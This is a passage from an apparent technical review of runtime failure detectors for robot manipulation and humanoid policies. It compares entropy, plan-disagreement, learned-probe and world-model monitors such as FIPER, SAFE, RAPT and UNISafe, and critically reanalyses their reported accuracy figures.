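In a hardware test, a mobile robot pushed a chair under a table, with the chair starting in positions outside the training data. The researchers set the threshold from ten successful runs and tested on ten successes and ten failures. The temporal consistency check caught eight failures and the progress check caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm. This is encouraging, but a monitor that catches three in four failures on average would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. Ten calibration runs are also too few for a conformal guarantee that the false-alarm rate is below about 9%,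 although the researchers aimed for 5%.

### Entropy

Römer and colleagues object that temporal consistency penalises a policy for settling on one plan. When the home robot first sees the mug, half its sampled plans go left and half go right. A moment later, all of them go left. The two batches differ greatly, although nothing is wrong.

Their alternative, action-chunk entropy, measures disorder within one batch. The monitor divides the space around the gripper into small cells, counts how many of the B samples fall into each cell c at a given future step, and computes

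E = − Σ<sub>c</sub> p<sub>c</sub> log₂ p<sub>c</sub>, with p<sub>c</sub> = n<sub>c</sub> / B

The score is the sum of E over all steps in the chunk. With cells 1 cm wide, the competent policy in the mug example fills two cells equally and has an entropy of 1 bit. The confused policy fills ten and has 3.3 bits, so it now correctly ranks as the more uncertain of the two. When the competent policy commits to the left, its entropy falls to zero.

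Treating each step separately keeps the computation manageable. With ten cells along each of three directions, a chunk of eight steps needs 8,000 cells, whereas a single histogram over whole chunks would need 10²⁴. Römer and colleagues calculate entropy from gripper positions even when the policy outputs joint angles, because uncertainty about where the gripper will go is easier to relate to the task.

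The measure still depends on how people performed the recorded movements. If they performed a movement in many different ways, the samples will also scatter in successful runs, which will raise the threshold and let some failures go undetected. Römer and colleagues leave open how to separate this variety from actual uncertainty.

### FIPER and the difference between novelty and failure

Römer and colleagues combine entropy with the random network distillation score from the previous section in a monitor named FIPER. It sums each score over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. It should therefore raise no alarm when the scene is unfamiliar but entropy is low, or when entropy rises briefly in a familiar scene.

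They tested it on five tasks. Three were simulated: pushing blocks into boxes of matching colour, stacking blocks, and pushing the T-shaped block. In many of these runs they changed the sizes of objects or the positions of targets. The two real tasks were folding a rope into a pretzel and the chair task, for which they reused Agia and colleagues' recordings. They calibrated on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one. In some rope runs they twisted the rope about its own axis, which was invisible at the start, and it sprang back only after the robot had laid one end down.

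Their run counts show how far novelty and failure come apart. Consider an ideal novelty detector that flags every run in altered conditions and no others. From the success rates that Römer and colleagues report, one can work out how well it would predict failure:

| Simulated task | Success, usual conditions | Success, altered conditions | Failures the ideal novelty detector catches | Successes it flags | Its balanced accuracy | FIPER's balanced accuracy |
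|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 89% | 57% | 92% | 66% | 63% | 66% |
| Stacking blocks | 60% | 36% | 83% | 64% | 59% | 73% |
| Pushing the T | 40% | 29% | 54% | 42% | 56% | 71% |

A detector that perfectly identified whether conditions had changed would predict failure only a little better than chance. With the T-shaped block, the policy failed in 60% of runs where conditions had not changed. A graded score can do better, because larger changes probably cause more failures. One of the simpler camera-based scores reached 75% on stacking, but it flagged every successful run on the chair.

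Römer and colleagues tested the distinction on the four groups of runs described in the first section. A useful score should be higher for failures in usual conditions than for successes in altered ones. Both parts of FIPER showed a clear gap in average score between these two groups, wider than the gaps for the methods they were compared with. However, the gap between failure and success was generally smaller for scores computed from actions than for those computed from images, which counts against this section's view. The researchers conclude that failures are harder to see in a policy's output than in its input.

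Over whole runs the order reversed, and entropy alone reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74 against 0.67 for the camera score. FIPER reached 0.78, but the average hides a large spread:

| Task | Test runs | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 400 | 75% | 43% |
| Stacking blocks | 800 | 84% | 38% |
| Pushing the T | 300 | 98% | 56% |
| Pretzel (real) | 20 | 100% | 30% |
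| Chair (real) | 20 | 100% | 7% |
| Average | | 92% | 35% |

About a third of successful runs therefore set off an alarm. The three simulated tasks average 0.70, and the two real tasks, with 20 test runs each, raise the overall average. The case for combining the scores also depends heavily on the chair task. Compared with entropy alone, FIPER lowered false alarms by 33 percentage points on the chair, six on the pretzel and one to three in simulation. For every method, Römer and colleagues picked the window length and type of threshold that scored best over these same tasks, so the comparison is fair, but the absolute figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

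These figures use a separate percentile threshold at each step, which FIPER's false alarm bound does not cover. The bound does cover the conformal band, for successful runs in the usual conditions. The band reached the same balanced accuracy of 0.78, with fewer than half as many false alarms but more missed failures. Its alarms came later, on average 47% of the way through the allotted time, compared with 30% for the percentile threshold. A constant conformal threshold had a lower balanced accuracy of 0.73. Römer and colleagues consider the covered thresholds better suited to detecting failures than to predicting them.

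They also tried raising an alarm when either score was too high. With the uncovered threshold, this caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successes. With a constant conformal threshold, it caught 93% of failures and flagged 57% of successes. They suggest that this rule may still suit settings where a failure could hurt someone.

The two groups disagree about temporal consistency, partly over the same data. Agia and colleagues report a balanced accuracy above 90% for it on the T-shaped block, while Römer and colleagues, using the published runs from that experiment, report 71%. Römer and colleagues added up distances over a window of 15 steps rather than the whole run, and averaged over ten threshold settings, which may explain much of the gap. They found that a running total can be more accurate but raises alarms much later, mainly because failed runs last longer. Their own best windows,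 25 and 50 steps, are also long enough to span the entire chair task, in which no run lasted more than 22 steps.

### VLA-FAIL

Sampling dozens of chunks at every decision is expensive for a large model. In *VLA-FAIL*, published in June 2026, Seligmann and colleagues compare only the chunks that the robot computes anyway. If the policy plans H actions and the robot carries out R of them, the disagreement between the old plan and the new one is

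d = (1/D) Σ<sub>j</sub> (1/v<sub>j</sub>) · (1/(H − R)) Σ<sub>i</sub> |a<sup>old</sup><sub>R+i, j</sub> − a<sup>new</sup><sub>i, j</sub>|

where j runs over the D = 3 directions in space and v<sub>j</sub> measures how far the gripper moves in that direction during the overlap. Dividing by v<sub>j</sub> makes a 1 cm disagreement count for more when the gripper is creeping towards a hole than when it is crossing the table. Because a healthy policy sometimes changes its plan, the score moves only a tenth of the way towards each new value of d, so only persistent disagreement raises it much.

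VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either this score or the feature distance described in the previous section exceeds its threshold. The researchers expected the two to catch different failures. Plan disagreement did well when the robot made fast, jerky movements, and feature distance when it endlessly retried the same action or fell back on a default movement. Together the two checks added 1 to 3 milliseconds to each decision.

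The paper also re-tests the older scores, with 32 samples each, on two VLAs. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the six real tasks and over the four parts of a simulated benchmark:

| Score | Smaller VLA, real | Larger VLA, real | Smaller VLA, simulated | Larger VLA, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Temporal consistency (STAC) | 0.48 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
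| Plan disagreement, one sample | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Feature distance | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| VLA-FAIL (both) | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.72 |

The columns are again not strictly comparable, but the ranking within each one is informative, and it changes a good deal from column to column. Temporal consistency is nearly perfect for the smaller model in simulation but the worst of the five on real tasks, so choosing it from the simulated results would have been a mistake for the real robot. Plan disagreement is the steadiest, and its averages match or beat those of its combination with feature distance. Seligmann and colleagues argue that only the combination is reliable across tasks, and it does come closer to the best score on some of them. But it raises an alarm when either part does, so it also inherits the weaker part's false alarms. On a real kitchen task with the larger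 model, plan disagreement scored 0.99, feature distance 0.62 and the two together 0.74.

Seligmann and colleagues say their monitor can miss some failures, such as a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. They suggest adding a vision-language model, as Sentinel does, and warn against relying on the monitor alone around people. These action scores also stay low when a robot with a steady plan does well outside its validated conditions, as when the home robot clears a thin-stemmed glass without breaking it.

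## The view that a detector must learn from recorded failures

Unfamiliar input and uncertain plans tend to accompany failure, but not always. A robot that puts a plate on the wrong shelf may show neither. Some researchers therefore record a robot's failed attempts as well as its successful ones and train a detector to tell them apart. *SAFE* adds that general-purpose robots are often given new tasks, so a monitor that treated everything unfamiliar as a failure would reject much of their work.

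The paper also claims that a VLA's internal features already differ between attempts that are going well and those that are failing, and in a similar way across tasks. The idea comes from research on language models, where a small classifier, called a probe, can often separate true answers from invented ones by reading the model's internal features. Because a probe leaves the network unchanged, its success shows that the information is present but not that the policy uses it.

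### How SAFE works

The researchers first run the VLA on several tasks and, at every decision, save the features from its last layer, just before the network turns them into motion. A VLA produces several lists of these numbers per decision, one for each output token or for each step of refining noise into an action. The researchers merge them into a single list e<sub>t</sub>, for instance by averaging. They then label each rollout y = 1 if it failed and y = 0 if it succeeded, without having to mark when the failure began.

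Next they train a small network g with two layers. It turns the features at each step into one number, a sigmoid function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1, and the score is the sum so far:

s<sub>t</sub> = Σ<sub>τ=1</sub><sup>t</sup> σ(g(e<sub>τ</sub>))

The score at step t therefore lies between 0 and t. Training minimises

L = Σ<sub>i</sub> [ y<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> (t − s<sub>t</sub>) + (1 − y<sub>i</sub>) Σ<sub>t</sub> s<sub>t</sub> ]

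where i runs over the recorded rollouts. This pushes the scores of failed rollouts up towards t and those of successful rollouts down towards zero.

Suppose the trained network adds about 0.1 per step while the home robot carries a plate normally, and 0.9 per step once the plate has fallen. After 50 steps, a good run has a score of 5. If the plate fell at step 30, the score is 30 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.9 = 21. The sum never goes down, so a robot that fumbles and recovers keeps the extra points until the end of the run. The score also grows during good runs, so a constant threshold would work badly. The threshold is instead the time-varying conformal band, calibrated on successful rollouts of the training tasks.

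Another version uses an LSTM, a network that keeps a running memory of earlier steps. It outputs a score between 0 and 1 directly, without the sum. Both versions train in under a minute and add less than a millisecond to each decision.

### What SAFE found on new tasks

The simulated tests used OpenVLA and two models from the company Physical Intelligence, π<sub>0</sub> and π<sub>0</sub>-FAST. OpenVLA and π<sub>0</sub>-FAST output motions as tokens, while π<sub>0</sub> refines random noise into motions. All three attempted each of the ten long household tasks in the LIBERO-10 benchmark 50 times, and the researchers kept three tasks out of training. A reimplementation of π<sub>0</sub> also attempted four tasks on each of two robots in a second simulator, SimplerEnv, with one task per robot kept out of training.

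LIBERO stops a rollout when the robot succeeds, but failing rollouts run until the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps would look perfect. To prevent this, the researchers cut every rollout of a task to the length of the shortest one before scoring.

For the real tests, a Franka research arm ran π<sub>0</sub>-FAST on 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, putting a marker in a cup and unfolding a cloth. The researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task and kept three random tasks out of training, repeating this with five different splits. The table gives the area under the ROC curve on a scale of 0 to 100:

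| Detector | Simulation, seen tasks | Simulation, unseen tasks | Real robot, seen tasks | Real robot, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, summed score | 81.4 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 64.2 |
| *SAFE*, LSTM | 82.3 | 77.0 | 77.3 | 58.7 |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine | 81.3 | 73.9 | 80.2 | 59.5 |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean | 80.9 | 69.6 | 80.4 | 60.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3 | 67.5 | 75.5 | 53.9 |
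| logpZO | 79.7 | 71.0 | 64.4 | 52.2 |

In simulation, the methods perform almost equally well on seen tasks and differ more on unseen ones. However, the competing methods also use the recorded failures. Each computes its score as the distance from past successes minus the distance from past failures. The experiment therefore compares ways of using failures and does not test whether a detector needs them.

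The lead on unseen simulated tasks also comes mostly from SimplerEnv, where the summed score beat the cosine method by 13.5 points but each robot had only one unseen task. Over the three LIBERO tests, the lead averages about one point. With π<sub>0</sub>-FAST, the temporal consistency score from the previous section did better than either version (85.3 against 80.4 and 84.5), though it required sampling ten action chunks at every decision.

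The results from the real robot are the most relevant to use in a home. On tasks that the detector had seen, a failed attempt had a higher peak score than a successful one about 87% of the time. On new tasks, this fell to 64% and varied by about six points between splits. The thresholds also produced a higher false alarm rate than the tolerated rate on unseen tasks in three of the five sets of tests, a problem that a later section discusses.

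The researchers suspect that failures on the real tasks were too varied to share a meaning. In simulation, features from π<sub>0</sub>-FAST's failed runs gathered in one region, which the paper calls a "failure zone", whatever the task. But the model also had one main way of failing in simulation, where its movements became unstable and the arm swung out of the camera's view. The shared signal may therefore reflect this kind of failure as much as any general sense that something is going wrong.

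### Finding the moment when a failure begins

Suppose a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl. The label for the whole rollout is "failure", so *SAFE* trains its detector to treat the good grasp as part of the failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, try to correct this by changing the training objective. They still use one label per rollout, so no one has to mark the moment of failure.

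Their first rule compares a failed rollout with a successful one. The highest score in the failed run should exceed the highest score in the successful run by a margin m, and the penalty for falling short is

max(0, m − max<sub>t</sub> s<sub>t</sub><sup>fail</sup> + max<sub>t</sub> s<sub>t</sub><sup>success</sup>)

Only the peak scores matter, so training no longer has to raise the score during the good grasp. Within each failed run, a second rule treats the step with the largest jump in score as the likely start of the failure, and requires the average score after that step to exceed the average before it by another margin. Training begins with the first rule alone, because the largest jump means little until the scores show some pattern.

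To check the guessed starting points, the researchers had GPT-5.2 mark the start of each failure on video. With OpenVLA, the marked start came on average 40% of the way through a rollout and the guessed one 42%. With π<sub>0</sub>, the figures were 48% and 47%. Averages can agree even when individual rollouts differ, so a second check is more informative. Training with the marked starts instead of the guessed ones raised balanced accuracy on unseen tasks from 83.4% to 83.6% with OpenVLA and from 89.2% to 92.4% with π<sub>0</sub>. Paying people to mark every failure would therefore improve accuracy little on these tasks.

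The change also made alarms come earlier. On unseen tasks with OpenVLA, alarms from the summed score in *SAFE* came on average 27% of a rollout's length after the marked start of the failure, or about eight seconds late in a 30-second task. The new detector's alarms came 2% before it. Park and colleagues attribute the delay to the running sum, which takes time to build up. Each figure covers only the failures that its detector caught.

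They also tested asking a vision-language model to detect failures, as Sentinel does. An 8-billion-parameter model that judged the video frames reached a balanced accuracy of 71%, against 84% for their detector, and took 2.3 seconds per step instead of one millisecond. The comparison puts the larger model at somewhat of a disadvantage, because judging a single frame as a failure was enough to classify the whole rollout as a failure.

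### Judging the action before the robot takes it

A robot's grip on a glass can look sound until a movement tips the glass over. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a monitor that scores both the current scene and the scene the planned action would lead to. The monitor gets its visual features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network that processes the camera views, rather than from the policy. A smaller network, trained on successes and failures, condenses these features into a short list of numbers, z<sub>t</sub>, and a risk between 0 and 1. The training target is 0 throughout successful rollouts and rises steadily from 0 at the first frame to 1 at the last in failed ones, which roughly allows for the early part of a failure looking normal.

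The researchers then freeze this detector and train a predictor F. Given z<sub>t</sub> and the planned actions A<sub>t</sub>, it estimates how the list will change over the next H steps:

ẑ<sub>t+H</sub> = z<sub>t</sub> + F(z<sub>t</sub>, A<sub>t</sub>)

The frozen detector scores this predicted list exactly as it scores a real one. The monitor raises an alarm if either risk crosses its own threshold.

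With OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, the detector alone raised its first alarm on average 45% of the way through a failed rollout, counting missed failures as 100%. Adding the predictor moved this to 33% and raised balanced accuracy from 74% to 77%. The predictor does depend on the actions, since its balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67% when it was given a plan from another run of the same task. With OpenVLA it looked only one control step ahead, so the gain there may come more from knowing what the arm is about to do than from predicting longer-term consequences.

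On a real two-armed robot, Liu and colleagues trained a separate monitor for each of three tasks and tested each on 40 rollouts. Balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes, compared with 69%, 89% and 68% for *SAFE*. Different results on one or two rollouts could close the first two gaps. The alarms didn't affect the robot's movements, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning about a planned action would have saved the task.

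### Does the signal come from the policy?

Liu and colleagues also question whether a VLA's features are especially informative about failure. When they plotted OpenVLA's features in two dimensions, successful and failed runs overlapped heavily. They trained a simple detector on averaged DINOv2 features, which come from a network with no connection to the policy. It scored 0.635 on a measure that rewards both accuracy and early alarms, while *SAFE* scored 0.622 with OpenVLA's own features. Much of the signal may therefore be visible in the camera image alone.

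A two-dimensional plot can hide a separation that exists in thousands of dimensions, though. Park and colleagues also obtained markedly better results than *SAFE* using features of the same model, so the policy's features seem to contain more information than *SAFE* extracted. It is still unclear whether they contain more than the image does.

A cleaner way to study the question is to change only what the policy sees. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, June 2026) did this in simulation by covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle. The objects, the instruction, the physics and the definition of success stayed the same. Each pair of runs started from an identical state, so the runs could diverge only because the policy acted on a different image. Over 100 runs on five tasks, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 57% to 17%.

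Linear probes were then trained on features from three of the model's 32 layers to recognise the last 15 or so steps before a failure. Within failed runs, the best probe reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.972. A score based on how much the policy's actions varied under slight image shaking reached 0.496, about chance. The action score therefore gave no warning of failures that could be detected from the features.

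The 0.972 score may overstate how well the probe detects failures. Mahato and Ren trained and tested it on runs with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so it may partly have recognised familiar runs. They also compared late steps with early steps of the same failed runs, so a probe that only tracked progress through a task could score well. They acknowledge both problems. When they applied the probe without retraining to runs with the camera image shifted horizontally or vertically, its score dropped to 0.689.

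The best probe also gave frequent warnings, despite its good ranking. The researchers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores in runs with unaltered images, and the probe still issued 3.3 separate warnings per run. Some of these may have been justified, since 43 of the 100 runs with unaltered images failed. But a threshold set on single steps, like the separate percentiles compared earlier, tends to produce frequent warnings. It is hard to explain why none of the 100 runs with altered colours failed, when nearly half had failed with normal colours. Without any failures, the researchers could not score the probe in that condition.

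### The cost of collecting failures

The better a home robot becomes, the longer its maker has to wait for the failures that the detector needs. If a policy succeeds with probability p, gathering n failures takes about n / (1 − p) attempts. Thirty failures take about 60 attempts at a 50% success rate, 600 at 95% and 1,500 at 98%. *SAFE* dropped a simulated task of picking up a can because the policy succeeded 98% of the time. Its real-world tests needed 780 labelled rollouts for 13 tasks.

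Some failures are also too dangerous to stage, such as spilling a full kettle. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) collect failures in a digital twin, a photorealistic virtual copy of the robot's surroundings. They use these runs to train a function Q that takes the robot's situation and a proposed action and returns a safety score. The score depends on whether the robot can see, recognise and grasp the object. Pairs of situations and actions that score at least zero form the safe set. When the policy proposes an action outside this set, the system adjusts the action in the direction that raises Q until it is inside.

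Unlike most monitors, this one also corrects the robot. On a real Franka arm, policies that had failed when disturbed mid-run succeeded consistently with the correction. Ahmed and Begum describe the safe set as one from which the policy is guaranteed to finish its task, but a learned Q only approximates that set. A twin that looks right may also behave wrongly when a wet handle slips. The three criteria concern grasping, so a robot that carries a full kettle to the sofa could satisfy all of them.

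### Can a detector recognise failures it has never seen?

A detector trained on failures is itself a neural network, so its output in an unfamiliar kitchen may be as arbitrary as the policy's. Defenders of the view reply with tests on unseen tasks, and the results of Park and colleagues are their best evidence. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, with thresholds that tolerate false alarm rates of 15% to 25%. The two real tests used π<sub>0.5</sub>, a successor to π<sub>0</sub>, on a different make of arm:

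| Test | *SAFE*, seen | *SAFE*, unseen | Hide-and-Seek, seen | Hide-and-Seek, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 82 | 78 | 85 | 83 |
| π<sub>0</sub>, simulated | 87 | 80 | 89 | 89 |
| π<sub>0.5</sub>, simulated | 79 | 64 | 86 | 71 |
| π<sub>0.5</sub>, real, cubes | 99 | 80 | 97 | 91 |
| π<sub>0.5</sub>, real, kitchen | 78 | 88 | 97 | 97 |

The real-robot figures are far better than the 64 that *SAFE* reported for its own unseen tasks. The two measures differ, but the older detector also does well here, so much of the improvement probably comes from the tasks. Two sets of related tasks, one with cubes and one in a kitchen, probably produce more similar failures than 13 assorted tasks. On the kitchen tasks, the older detector did better on unseen tasks than on seen ones, which suggests that the choice of tasks matters as much as whether the detector was trained on them.

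Liu and colleagues found much weaker transfer. When they kept three LIBERO-10 tasks out of training, their monitor reached 68% balanced accuracy on those tasks, and *SAFE* reached 65%. They also set the thresholds using successful runs of the unseen tasks, and a robot facing a new task would not have such runs. They suggest that transfer may depend on the range of tasks and kinds of failure in the training data.

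All three groups held out tasks, but none held out a kind of failure. A robot that has never put a marker in a cup may still fail at it by missing the grasp, as it did with the ball and the carrot. A detector's success on such a task is therefore little evidence that it would catch a kind of failure absent from the recordings. Mahato and Ren came closest to testing this. When they changed the cause of failure from a blocked view to a shifted one, the probe lost more than half of its advantage over chance.

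A maker can add new failures to the training data as robots in homes produce them, and retraining takes minutes. But the detector would then cover each new kind of failure only after some robot had failed that way, which may be acceptable for a dropped towel but not for a spilled kettle.

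## The view that a failed prediction of what happens next is the warning sign

A monitor can work without recorded failures if it has a world model, which predicts what normally follows from the robot's movements. A large gap between the prediction and the real sensor reading is the reason to stop relying on the policy. Such a gap can reveal physical changes that a still image does not show, such as a slippery floor, a weak motor or a box that is heavier than it looks.

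### Scoring a prediction

For each sensor reading j, the model predicts an expected value μ<sub>j</sub> and a spread σ<sub>j</sub>, which is the size of error to expect from noise. If s<sub>j</sub> is the real reading and D the number of readings, a basic score is

score = (1/D) Σ<sub>j</sub> ((s<sub>j</sub> − μ<sub>j</sub>) / σ<sub>j</sub>)²

Dividing by the spread gives a 1 cm error much more weight on a stiff arm than on a swinging cable. If the model estimates its own errors well, each term averages about 1 in normal use.

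Suppose the home robot trained with boxes of up to 2 kg, and its owner asks it to lift a 6 kg box of books. The robot commands its gripper to rise, and the model predicts a height of 5.0 cm after half a second, with a spread of 0.3 cm. The arm sags and reaches only 3.8 cm. The error is four times the expected spread, so this term of the score is 4² = 16. A novelty score based on the camera image would probably stay low, because a box of books looks like a box of cushions.

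An error of four standard deviations is too common to justify an alarm by itself. If the noise is normally distributed, each sensor produces an error at least that large about once in 16,000 steps, or about every five minutes at 50 steps a second. This is one reason to set the threshold from the peak error in each whole run.

The ensemble method from the section on the policy's uncertainty also works with models that predict the robot's next state. PETS, a 2018 method for planning a robot's movements, combined such an ensemble with predicted spreads. Suppose five models predict the height of the box before the lift. For an ordinary box, they predict 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1 cm, with a standard deviation under 0.1 cm. As the arm strains, the models receive motor currents higher than any in training, and their predictions become 2.2, 3.1, 4.1, 4.6 and 5.0 cm, with a standard deviation of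 about 1 cm. Disagreement can therefore give a warning before a movement ends, but only if the readings already contain a trace of the change. Prediction error can reveal a change without such a trace, but the monitor has to wait for the outcome.

An early paper, *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021), used prediction to look for altered physics in simulated control tasks. It focused on changes that do not affect the agent's performance. A monitor that looks only for failures would miss these changes, even though the agent has left its training conditions.

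### RAPT on a humanoid robot

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), in *RAPT*, describe a real incident much like the heavy box, in which a humanoid in their laboratory met a load that was not in its simulated training, made a fast movement and nearly hit itself. Their monitor runs on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, and checks about 140 readings from the joints and body but uses no camera. It runs 50 times a second, and each check takes 1.6 milliseconds.

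RAPT trains its monitor's network in under 15 minutes on normal simulated runs of four tasks (walking, two dances and throwing). For walking, the network predicts the next readings. For the other tasks, it compresses recent readings and tries to reproduce the current ones, so the score measures whether these fit the recent ones. RAPT therefore only partly tests this view. In a comparison of 48 trained variants, the choice between predicting and reproducing changed the average detection rate by only half a percentage point.

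A simulated robot differs from a real one in friction, sensor noise and delays, which would cause constant false alarms. To correct for this, the real robot first performs the task briefly under normal conditions while the monitor records the highest error for each reading. A fault already present during that run would become part of "normal". The monitor then raises an alarm in any of three cases:

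- The error of a single reading exceeds its recorded peak by more than five standard deviations.
- The average error over all readings exceeds its peak by more than three standard deviations.
- A reading leaves the range it covered in normal runs, widened by a margin of 20% on the real robot. This plain range check uses no learned model.

Checking each reading individually matters because most faults affect only a few readings. If one reading out of 140 has a squared error of 16 and the rest average 1, the overall average is only 1.1. Among the 48 variants, those that used the highest individual error detected about 14 percentage points more of the disturbed runs than those that used the average.

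In the main simulated test, the researchers ran 4,096 robots per task and disturbed half of them with 15 kinds of fault, including sensor errors, altered physics and communication failures. They allowed false alarms in 0.5% of normal runs. On the real robot, they did 24 runs disturbed by pushes, soft ground, added loads, different shoes and obstacles. The strongest competing learned method, LSTM-VAE, is also a network that reproduces normal readings.

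| Monitor | Simulation: disturbed runs detected | Real robot: detected out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| RAPT, learned checks only | 75% | 16 |
| RAPT with range check | 72% | 18 |
| Range check only | not reported | 15 |
| LSTM-VAE | 32% (38% with range check) | 12 |

The paper summarises these results as improvements of 37% in simulation and 12.5% on hardware, but both figures are differences in percentage points. In simulation, the detection rate nearly doubled, from 38% to 75%. On hardware, it rose by a fifth, from 62.5% with the range check to 75%.

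On the real robot, the learned checks added three detections. They could not have reduced the number, because the full monitor includes the range check. Any harm they did would show up as false alarms, and the researchers made only three normal runs on the robot. None of the three caused an alarm, but there would be about a 30% chance of that even if a third of normal runs caused one. The simulated result comes from far more runs, so it is better evidence that learned checks help, provided that the simulated faults resemble real ones.

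The monitor can also help to explain an alarm. RAPT identifies which readings in the last four seconds contributed most to the error and passes this pattern to a large language model, which chooses among 21 causes. The model named the right cause in 12 of 16 real failures, and in 14 when it also received one camera image. The monitor had already detected all 16, so these results do not apply to failures it missed. The monitor also revealed poorly tuned wrist motors that the range check had missed. Tracking the same error over months might show wear, which a later section discusses.

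### Data-centre cables and surgical instruments

RAPT cannot detect a dropped cable unless the drop disturbs the robot's joints. Ward, Ho and colleagues trained a world model on gripper-camera images as well as joint readings and commands (*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, 2026). Their two-armed robot handled cables in a data centre while a technician steered it from over 7,000 miles away. The world model has fewer than 600,000 trainable parameters because an existing NVIDIA image network first compresses the images.

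The researchers compared two scores from this model. One is the prediction error, and the other is the average spread that the model predicts, which needs no comparison with the outcome. They trained on 83 normal runs and tested on nine failures, mostly dropped cables. Another 14 normal runs served for setting the threshold and measuring false alarms, and the researchers averaged the results over 32 ways of dividing them:

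| Score | Failures detected | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted spread | 95.1% | 12.1% |
| Prediction error | 87.5% | 11.7% |
| logpZO | 91.3% | 13.2% |

With nine failures, each one accounts for 11 percentage points. The predicted spread beat logpZO by about a third of one failure, which is too little to rank them. A person controlled the robot throughout, so the study shows that a world model can detect dropped cables but does not test it on a learned policy.

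The uncertainty rose sharply before one of the drops, while the cable still appeared to be in the gripper. It returned to normal once the dropped cable was out of view, so a monitor built this way would have to keep its alarm on after the uncertainty falls. The uncertainty also rose during ordinary attempts to grasp a cable, which were a small part of the training data.

Huang and colleagues found a much larger difference between scores. Their surgical study had four tasks: picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post in simulation, and pulling back tissue and inserting a small tube on real hardware. It included 320 failures of 20 types, and the researchers induced 230 of those failures. Their world model, trained on successful demonstrations, uses four past images and the next four commands to predict, in compressed form, which images are likely after those commands.

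Their best score works like logpZO, except that its flow model also receives the earlier images and the commands, so it scores the image as a consequence of what came before. The table shows results from the wrist camera:

| Type of failure | Flow score with history and commands | Same, without commands | Prediction error | logpZO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds wrongly to commands | 20 of 20 | 11 | 6 | 6 |
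| Ring slips | 20 of 20 | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| Ring task, arm drifts sideways | 20 of 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Needle starts in an unusual place | 20 of 20 | 20 | 6 | 20 |
| All 320 failures | 95.6% | 83.4% | 19.7% | 61.9% |

The first row is the closest test of this section's view. The researchers changed how far and in which direction the arm moved for a given command, so that individual images could look normal while the arm's response was wrong. Knowing the commands nearly doubled the number of detections. In the fourth row, the starting image itself is unusual, and logpZO did just as well.

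Plain prediction error did badly even though it came from the same model. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it compares the outcome with a single prediction and so counts normal variation as error. If tissue can fold to the left or the right, a single prediction will often be wrong even in successful runs, which raises the alarm threshold. The flow score can treat both folds as normal.

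They also tried a version of the uncertainty score from Ward and colleagues, and it detected only 4.1% of failures. They computed it from the variation among 16 samples from their own flow model, whereas Ward and colleagues trained a model to output the spread directly. The result shows that a score that works well in one system may be useless in another, but not that the original method would fail on surgical tasks.

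The camera's position mattered about as much as the choice of score. The best score's detection rate fell from 95.6% with the wrist camera to 46.2% with a fixed camera. The wrist-camera monitor's detection rate was 98.7% for failures that the researchers induced and 87.8% for those that the policy produced by itself. The second figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use. The monitor's alarms came on average 0.98 seconds after the failure began.

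### Steering away from uncertain states

An alarm is of little use if it comes too late to prevent the failure. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes UNISafe, a system that uses a world model to keep the robot away from known kinds of failure and from states where the model's predictions are unreliable. It checks each proposed action and replaces any that would lead towards either.

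The researchers train five small networks to predict the world model's next state, each with its own expected value and spread. They then separate ignorance from chance. A toppling block may land in many places, and five well-trained networks would all predict the same wide spread. In a situation missing from the training data, each network may instead predict a narrow spread around a different place. If f<sub>k</sub> is the prediction of network k and H measures how spread out a distribution is, the uncertainty is

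u = H( (1/K) Σ<sub>k</sub> f<sub>k</sub> ) − (1/K) Σ<sub>k</sub> H(f<sub>k</sub>)

The first term is the spread of all the predictions pooled together, and the second is the average spread of each one alone. For two networks with the same spread σ and predictions a distance Δ apart, the version of H that the researchers use gives

u = −ln[ (1 + e<sup>−Δ²/4σ²</sup>) / 2 ]

When two predictions are 1 cm apart, their disagreement score u is 0.63 if each has a spread of 0.3 cm, but only 0.03 if each has a spread of 2 cm. In the second case, chance accounts for most of the gap between the predictions.

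Conformal prediction on held-out runs supplies a threshold ε for u. The system then treats any state with u above ε as a failure, just as it treats a collapsed tower. To plan ahead, it computes a safety value V for each state z. Leaving out a discount factor, the definition is

V(z) = min{ m(z), max<sub>a</sub> V(z′) }, with m(z) = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

Here z′ is the predicted state after action a, κ is a positive constant, and ℓ comes from a classifier trained on labelled failures and is negative in a known failure. V is negative if even the best sequence of actions ends in a known failure or an uncertain state. The system executes the policy's action if V stays above a small margin, and otherwise substitutes the action that best preserves safety. If the substitute is too uncertain, the robot halts.

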